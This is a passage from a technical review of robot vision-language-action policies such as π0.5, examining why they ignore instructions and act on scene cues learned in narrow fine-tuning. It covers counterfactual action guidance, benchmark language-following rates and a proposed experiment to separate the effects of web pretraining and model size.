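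The study does not claim that this reorganisation affects the robots' behaviour, and its evidence would not support that claim. One test would be to replace a middle layer's scene-grouped values with the object-grouped values from before fine-tuning and see whether the arm changes its target.

An experiment by Fang and colleagues comes closer to an intervention, because it alters the policy's output without retraining it. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

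*a* = *a*(no instruction) + ω [*a*(instruction) − *a*(no instruction)].

Suppose the arm would move 8 cm left without an instruction, towards the object from training, and only 4 cm left with the instruction. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right, which is the correct direction but not far enough. Setting ω = 3 triples this shift, giving −8 + 3 × 4 = +4, so the arm moves 4 cm to the right, towards the requested object.

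Using a separately trained model to predict the movement without an instruction raised the share of LIBERO-CF trials in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3%, and the share in which it completed the requested task from 13.2% to 21.7%. So the instruction must already push π0.5's movements in the right direction in some of the trials it fails on its own. π0.5 still did the training task in 36.2% of trials, so in many trials the push was absent or too weak for this amplification to help.

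### Fine-tuning as a source of the cue

All the policies in the object-replacement tests had first been fine-tuned on small datasets. For the simulated tests, that dataset was LIBERO, where most scenes come with a single task. More generally, Fang and colleagues write that when the demonstrations cover only a few of the tasks possible in a scene, the fine-tuned policy learns to associate the scene with those few, even if the other tasks were common in the larger pretraining data.

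The fine-tuning data alone could therefore have produced the failure. In a LIBERO-Object scene, the image determines the instruction, so by the earlier bound the instruction cannot reduce the training error. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.4% of trials on this set with the instruction and 98.2% when Fang and colleagues removed it. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions that came close to the normal one on RoboCasa, and that policy was built on Qwen3-VL, a web-pretrained vision-language model with four billion parameters. A policy built on a model that already knows words can therefore still fit such data while ignoring the instruction.

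π0.5's scores across benchmarks also suggest that its reliance on these cues depends on the fine-tuning data. MESA's formula can be applied to the other two studies by counting the original task as the wrong one.

| Test of π0.5 | Does the scene reveal the task in the fine-tuning data? | Language following rate |
|---|---|---|
| MESA, one arm, familiar tasks | no | 88% |
| LIBERO-CF, average of four sets | usually | 18% |
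| LIBERO-Object, replaced object | yes | 14% |
| Real robot, replaced object | apparently | 7% |

The tests differ in more than the fine-tuning data. MESA's figure comes from tasks the policy had practised, while the other tests use combinations of scene and task it had not practised. The gap is still very large for one model, and it is in the direction expected from the fine-tuning data.

π0.5's internal representations also fit this account. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, the model had trained on a broad mixture of web and robot data, and its representations of the instructions were grouped by object. They were grouped by scene only after the narrow fine-tuning. However, the LIBERO scenes were unfamiliar to the model before fine-tuning, so it could not have linked them to any task. The researchers did not examine how the model before fine-tuning arranges instructions for scenes from its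 own pretraining data, where a cue learned from the pooled data would show up.

The fine-tuning explanation does not rule out the pooled data as a cause either, since the coke-can failure occurred in policies trained on OXE. If ten scenes with one task each can teach π0.5 to ignore a noun, a pool of many narrow sub-datasets could plausibly do the same, unless the pool's overall variety or the web data prevents it. π0's shortcut after fine-tuning on two bags does not settle whether pooled data has this effect, because that fine-tuning also paired each view with one task.

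Kim and colleagues add a reason why the pretrained part might make matters worse. Vision-language models learn to describe pictures, so their representations keep details, such as viewpoint and background, that are irrelevant to which task to do. A policy that inherits these representations can easily connect such details to actions. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with their method, DILL, the plain VLA started from a web-pretrained model and never succeeded in a swapped test, which is consistent with this idea. However, they did not compare it with the same network trained from scratch, which might have taken the shortcut just as often.

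### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether web pretraining or model size reduces reliance on spurious task cues, researchers would have to vary them separately. They could train a small and a large version of one architecture on the same pooled dataset, each once from scratch and once from web-pretrained weights. They would first run swapped tests on robots already in the pool, which requires no further training. They would then fine-tune each policy twice, once on data that pairs every scene with one task and once on data with several tasks per scene, and repeat the tests. Testing four policies at three stages gives 12 conditions.

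If web-pretrained policies passed the first swapped tests and the others did not, web pretraining would protect against cues in the pool. If they then failed after the narrow fine-tuning, users would be reintroducing the problem, and the fix would be to change how they collect their own demonstrations. If they failed before any fine-tuning, the problem would come from the pool itself, and broader fine-tuning data might or might not fix it.

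Several of the existing studies contain part of this experiment.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| PG-FM and π0 in MESA | robot pretraining, with the architecture and web pretraining fixed | scenes that hint at a wrong task, and a version without web pretraining |
| π0.5 with and without web data | continued training on web examples | a version that starts without web-pretrained weights, and swapped tests |
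| π0.5 before and after fine-tuning in *Encoded but Not in Control* | the effect of narrow fine-tuning on internal representations | the robot's behaviour before fine-tuning |
| GR00T N1.6 and the other policies in MESA | partly, the effect of freezing the language model | the same policy with the language model left free to change |

None of the four varies model size. The last row deserves a closer test, because freezing the pretrained part is a simple precaution. A frozen language model keeps its pretrained representations of words and objects, but the network that turns these representations into movements still learns from the robot data, and in LIBERO-Object that network could learn to identify the target from the image instead of the instruction. A simple test would fine-tune GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO-Object twice, once with its language model frozen and once with it trainable, and then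 name a different object in the instruction.

A policy trained from scratch may complete too few tasks to show which one it tends to attempt. In MESA, Diffusion Policy completed the instructed one-armed task in only 1.6% of familiar trials. Researchers would probably have to record which object the arm approaches, as *Encoded but Not in Control* does, as well as which task it completes. If no wrong tasks occur, ruling out a 5% rate of them takes 60 trials per condition, or 720 trials for a single pairing of scene and instruction.
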